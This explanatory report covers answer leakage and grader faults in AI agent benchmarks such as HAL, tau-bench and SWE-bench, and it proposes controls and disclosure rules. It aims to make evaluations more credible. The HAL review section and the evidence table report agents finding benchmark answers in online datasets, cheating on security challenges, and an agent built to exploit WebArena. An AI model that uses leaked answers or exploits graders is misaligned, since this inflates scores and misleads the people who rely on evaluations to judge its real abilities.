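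Scores being compared should also come from the same version of the tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checked 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks against the tools' descriptions and confirmed seven defects. One tau2-bench tool, which adds data to a customer's phone plan, accepts suspended lines when it should refuse them. On test cases built around this fault, the grader rewarded the faulty tool's result and failed the repaired tool's. Repairing a tool can therefore change a score even if the agent behaves as before.

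Network access and the token budget affect both what an agent can do and which leaks it can reach. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a study in which hacking agents kept improving as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude. A larger budget also allows more searches. Claude Opus 4.6 had used about 30 million tokens before it identified the benchmark as BrowseComp, whereas HAL's browser agent was limited to 20 steps. A low leak count from short runs doesn't show that a benchmark is safe for longer ones.

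Measured leakage rates depend on the date, because copies of questions accumulate online while benchmark makers repair old leaks. They also depend on the audit method, because auditors differ on what counts as a leak, as the estimates for Cybench showed. A few confirmed cases are enough to prove that a leak exists, but comparing rates requires knowing how many false alarms and misses the method produces on each benchmark.

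### Three ways to count the same leaks

The denominator, meaning the total that a leak count is divided by, can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks on each of three invented benchmarks, and every attempt that uses a leaked answer succeeds:

| Benchmark | Successes | Successes using a leak | Share of all attempts | Share of successes | Successes with leak blocked | Points lost |
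|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30% | 33% | 87 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 12% | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 20% | 40% | 35 | 15 |

Benchmark A looks worst by share of attempts, B by share of successes, and C by points lost. Someone correcting a published score needs the points lost. The share of attempts is more useful for studying how often agents take leaked answers. The share of successes is more useful for judging how likely a given success is to involve a leaked answer.

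Comparing benchmarks by points lost can understate how much leakage distorts scores on a hard benchmark, because an agent that scores 20% can lose at most 20 points. Benchmark B loses fewer points than benchmark C but a larger share of its original score, 40% compared with 30%.

### HAL's shared harness and transcript review

HAL is the main attempt to run many benchmarks under common conditions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 30 agent benchmarks and chose nine, covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. They left out security tests, which were difficult to add to the harness. They ran nine models on the chosen benchmarks in 21,730 attempts, for about $40,000. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models with the same scaffold.

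HAL standardises the logging, the connections to models and the machines agents run on, but it doesn't use the same agent on every benchmark. For instance, AssistantBench has a browser agent, while USACO has a programming agent with memory. The general-purpose agent, the Generalist, covers only three benchmarks in the main results. Most results also come from a single run, because repeating them would have cost too much. HAL is therefore better for comparing models on one benchmark than for comparing leaks between benchmarks.

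Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model checks transcripts against written criteria. The review revealed both the leak in tau-bench's few-shot prompt and the eight AssistantBench cases in which an agent found the answer online.

Their abstract describes agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, but the published examples are less clear-cut:

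- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find a link to dog genome files. It searched for ordinary words from the question, clicked on a Hugging Face result and found its question in another benchmark's dataset. It noted that this seemed to be a benchmark task and went back to searching for the genome files.
- On a question about the nearest late-night restaurant to a park, the same model found the answer, McDonald's, in a dataset it recognised as a test for AI systems. It then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to check the answer.
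- GPT-4.1 found an answer in a summary of an arXiv paper, decided not to use it and submitted a blank.

Two of the three agents didn't use the answer they found, so the eight cases show exposure to answers and can't be converted into points lost. The count may also be incomplete, since Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many cases Docent missed. They checked samples of Docent's findings by hand for three other criteria and confirmed 87% to 100% of them, but they didn't report such a check for cheating.

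HAL has since grown to 26,597 attempts, but Kapoor and colleagues have paused adding new models while they study reliability. Its results therefore don't cover the newest agents, which may search more persistently.

### When the grader runs only half the time

HAL publishes its transcripts, so outsiders can check its scores. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated parts of the HAL and tau2-bench leaderboards from their public files, without running any agents.

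On the airline version of tau-bench, the Generalist, a general-purpose agent, scored an average of 13 points lower than a scaffold made for the benchmark. The average covers nine models and the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the airline's database. Much of the difference came from the grader rather than from the agent's ability.

Tau-bench grades a conversation only after the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human employee, or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without either happening, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded the attempt as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised scaffold's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

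Liu graded the missing attempts by replaying the agent's recorded actions under the benchmark's own rules. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, matching the other scaffold. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, many of which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that do require a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The Generalist had therefore solved some tasks without getting credit on HAL, but the full 13-point gain overstates how much useful work was missed.

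Liu also found a fault that could make an agent look as if it had seen the answers. To check whether the database is in the right state, the grader runs the reference solution in the same simulated environment that the agent used. The environment adds the grader's actions to its list of actions, and HAL stored that list as the agent's own. The grader's actions appear in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent used no tools, but the complete reference solution still appears.

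An auditor who relied on these lists could report dozens of leaks that never happened, because the lists include the grader's actions as well as the model's. The grader's actions are usually at the end of a list but sometimes in the middle, so cutting off the end doesn't remove them all. An early version of Liu's audit missed 73 attempts in which they appeared only in the middle. Liu separated the grader's actions from the model's by comparing each list with the tool calls in the model's raw output.

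HAL's cost figures were also wrong in 70 of 134 runs because the software counted every model call twice, once in each of two layers of logging. An evaluator who tried to match agents by reported token use could have given one twice the budget of another.

Tau2-bench shows that the grader's version also has to stay fixed. When Liu regraded four older files with a newer grader, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the software rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The software issued warnings about individual calls but still produced a score.

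These faults aren't leaks, but the 13-point gap is about as large as the 14 points Claude Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's strict coding harness. Reading transcripts for leaks is of limited use if the scores are wrong. HAL's maintainers confirmed its three errors within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard, but the archived scores haven't changed.

Faulty tasks can also distort scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Dropping them raised the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, because agents solved only about 1.6% of the dropped tasks on all five attempts. A leaked answer could help an agent pass a task that can't be solved honestly, so scores on a benchmark with many faulty tasks may also fall more when the leaks are closed.

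### Matched controls and the need for a baseline

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) assesses HAL's nine benchmarks for three leakage routes: exposure in training, retrieval during the test, and leaks through the test software or scaffold. It rates each route open, partly open, closed or unknown. A route is rated closed only if the evidence that it is closed is complete, so missing records can't make a benchmark look safe.

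None of the 27 ratings was "closed". Retrieval was open on seven of the nine benchmarks and partly open on the other two. The researchers confirmed leaks on only four benchmarks (AssistantBench, SciCode, tau-bench and USACO), all through the test software or scaffold.

Yang and colleagues confirmed no retrieval during the test, which is hard to reconcile with the eight AssistantBench cases in HAL's own review. Strict rules about evidence may explain the discrepancy. For GAIA, HAL's records listed 29 visits to copies of the benchmark, but the Generalist scaffold made those visits and the audit covered a different scaffold, so Yang and colleagues left GAIA as unknown. Such judgments are also hard to make consistently. Before discussing their ratings, the two reviewers agreed on the confirmed leaks for only four of the nine benchmarks.

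Yang and colleagues also tested whether models do better on SWE-bench Verified because they saw it in training. They matched 199 of its tasks with ordinary bug fixes from the same software projects. The fixes in each pair were merged within a year of each other, differed by at most one changed file, and had bug reports of similar length. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each report without tools and predicted up to three files that the fix had changed. A model that remembered the benchmark should do better on its tasks than on the matched fixes.

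Before comparing results, the researchers checked whether the reports revealed the answer. Of the 199 benchmark reports, 63 (31.7%) contained the name or path of a correct file, as did 57 of the control reports (28.6%). The difference of six reports could easily be chance, so the benchmark's rate is not by itself evidence of a serious leak. People who report bugs often mention the file involved.

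After removing every pair with such a cue, and one pair in which both tasks concerned the same problem, Yang and colleagues had 100 pairs:

| Model | Benchmark tasks | Control tasks | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 | −7 to 21 |

Both differences are in the direction expected from memorisation, but both intervals include zero. The benchmark reports left after removing the cues averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, so the results may not apply to longer reports.

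In a further test, the models had to reproduce the fix itself. The automatic scorer flagged three responses as reproductions, but human reviewers rejected two of them. The scorer also missed four of the five responses that the reviewers considered real reproductions. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion from this test.

The experiment concerned training contamination, but auditors could use the same design for leaks during a test. They could run a leak detector on similar tasks from outside the benchmark to measure how often it flags normal work. Subtracting that rate from the benchmark's rate would estimate leakage better than using the benchmark's rate alone.

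### The evidence for each surface

The table shows the strongest evidence of distortion for each kind of surface. The scaffold has its own row because it can leak answers on any benchmark.

| Surface | Where the answer sits | How the agent reaches it | Strongest evidence of distortion | Comparable as points lost? | Main control and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Dataset copies, papers, other agents' logs | Search results or opened pages | BrowseComp scores fell by up to 5.1 points with safeguards on (Pang and colleagues) | Roughly | Blocklists and transcript checks; constant upkeep and some lost sources |
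| Fixed document collections | Copies of the test, telling file names | Retriever or command line | Planted answers raised scores by 11 to 18 points (Luo and Peng) | No, researchers planted the leak for every question | Searching the collection for test material; no test of finding recent information |
| Code repositories | Later commits, merged fixes, newer releases | Git commands or downloads | SWE-bench Pro scores fell by up to 20.7 points in a strict harness (Jain) | Roughly | Removing later commits and limiting the network; some lost documentation and tasks |
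| Security challenges | Write-ups and published flags | Web search | 37.1% of passes involved cheating (Kouremetis and colleagues) | No, this is a share of successes | Enforced rules or live competitions; transcript review or results that nobody can repeat |
| Simulated sites and other local environments | Configuration files, tests, error messages | Opening a file or reading a tool's reply | An agent built to exploit WebArena scored nearly 100% | No, this shows what is possible, not what ordinary agents did | Keeping answers and grader outside the environment; engineering work |
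| Scaffold | Prompts, instruction files, memory | The model receives it automatically | ForgeCode's score fell by about 10 points with a clean scaffold | Roughly, but the new scaffold differed in other ways too | Independent runs with a clean scaffold; loss of the developer's legitimate improvements |

Code repositories have the largest measured score loss, but the same audit found a loss of less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Losses on BrowseComp ranged from 0.1 to 5.1 points. Losses therefore vary as much between models on one surface as they appear to vary between surfaces.

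No study in the table tested the same model and scaffold on two of these surfaces, first with real leaks open and then with them closed. AcquaBench kept the model and documents the same across four ways of delivering information, but its leaks were artificial.

HAL already has the harness for a better comparison. An evaluator could choose one scaffold that works on several benchmarks, run every task with the leaks open and again with them closed, and compare how much the score on each benchmark drops. Three runs under each condition would multiply HAL's cost by six, to roughly $240,000. The evaluator would also need larger benchmarks, because HAL's shortened version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks. Each task is therefore worth 2 points, so a small leak would be impossible to detect.

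### Private tasks, new tasks and published access rules

Keeping tasks private prevents agents from finding copies of them online. Kapoor and colleagues plan to work with the makers of GAIA and AssistantBench on secure access to the private questions. They warn that the private set may contain a different mix of questions from the public set. A lower score on the private set would therefore not prove that the public set had leaked.

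Even when a benchmark's tasks are private, a search agent sends parts of each question to outside websites, and outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to publish some tasks for inspection and keep a matched set private.

Newly written tasks keep agents from finding old solutions and developers from putting answers in a scaffold. They lose this advantage as people publish solutions, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare, because a new edition may be more difficult.

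Matched controls can help with that. Yang and colleagues found a suitable match for 199 of 200 tasks, though they had 5,172 candidate fixes. A precise comparison would take many more tasks. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for GPT-4.1 was ±13 points. Reducing it to ±3 points would take about 1,900 pairs, since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

Publicly stating what an agent was allowed to access takes almost no effort and keeps people from comparing an online score with an offline one by mistake, though it doesn't close any leak. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* gives a badge to agents whose developers mention any filtering, and it separates results on all 2,500 questions from those on the text-only subset. This is a useful start, but an agent can get the badge for filtering mentioned only for an earlier version, and the badge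 doesn't show what the filter blocks.

### What a score report should disclose

Readers need enough information to tell what the agent could access, whether the grader worked and how the evaluator handled leaks. A report should include:

- the exact model, scaffold and settings, with limits on tokens, steps and time
- the tools, network access and blocklist in force, and the rules in the prompt
- the dates of the runs and the versions of the tasks, tools and grader
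- the number of attempts, and how many of them the grader actually scored
- how many transcripts someone checked for leaks, by what method, and how often that method is wrong on this benchmark
- the number of leaks among successes and among failures
- whether the evaluator reran flagged attempts, marked them wrong or left the score unchanged
- any route to the answers that nobody has checked

Liu argues that a result reported as "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped readers from misjudging the Generalist. For leaks, readers can calculate every measure in the three-benchmark example from four numbers: attempts, successes, successes that used a leak, and successes with the leak closed. Only the last requires another run, but without it readers can't tell how many points the leak added to the score.

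Transcripts should accompany the scores, with each action labeled as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's. Corrections should also go into the downloadable files, since a notice on a website won't reach people who already have the data.

Kapoor and colleagues encrypt HAL's transcripts to keep automated programs from collecting them. The decryption script is on HAL's website and, as Liu notes, uses a fixed passphrase, so the encryption has the same weakness as BrowseComp's.
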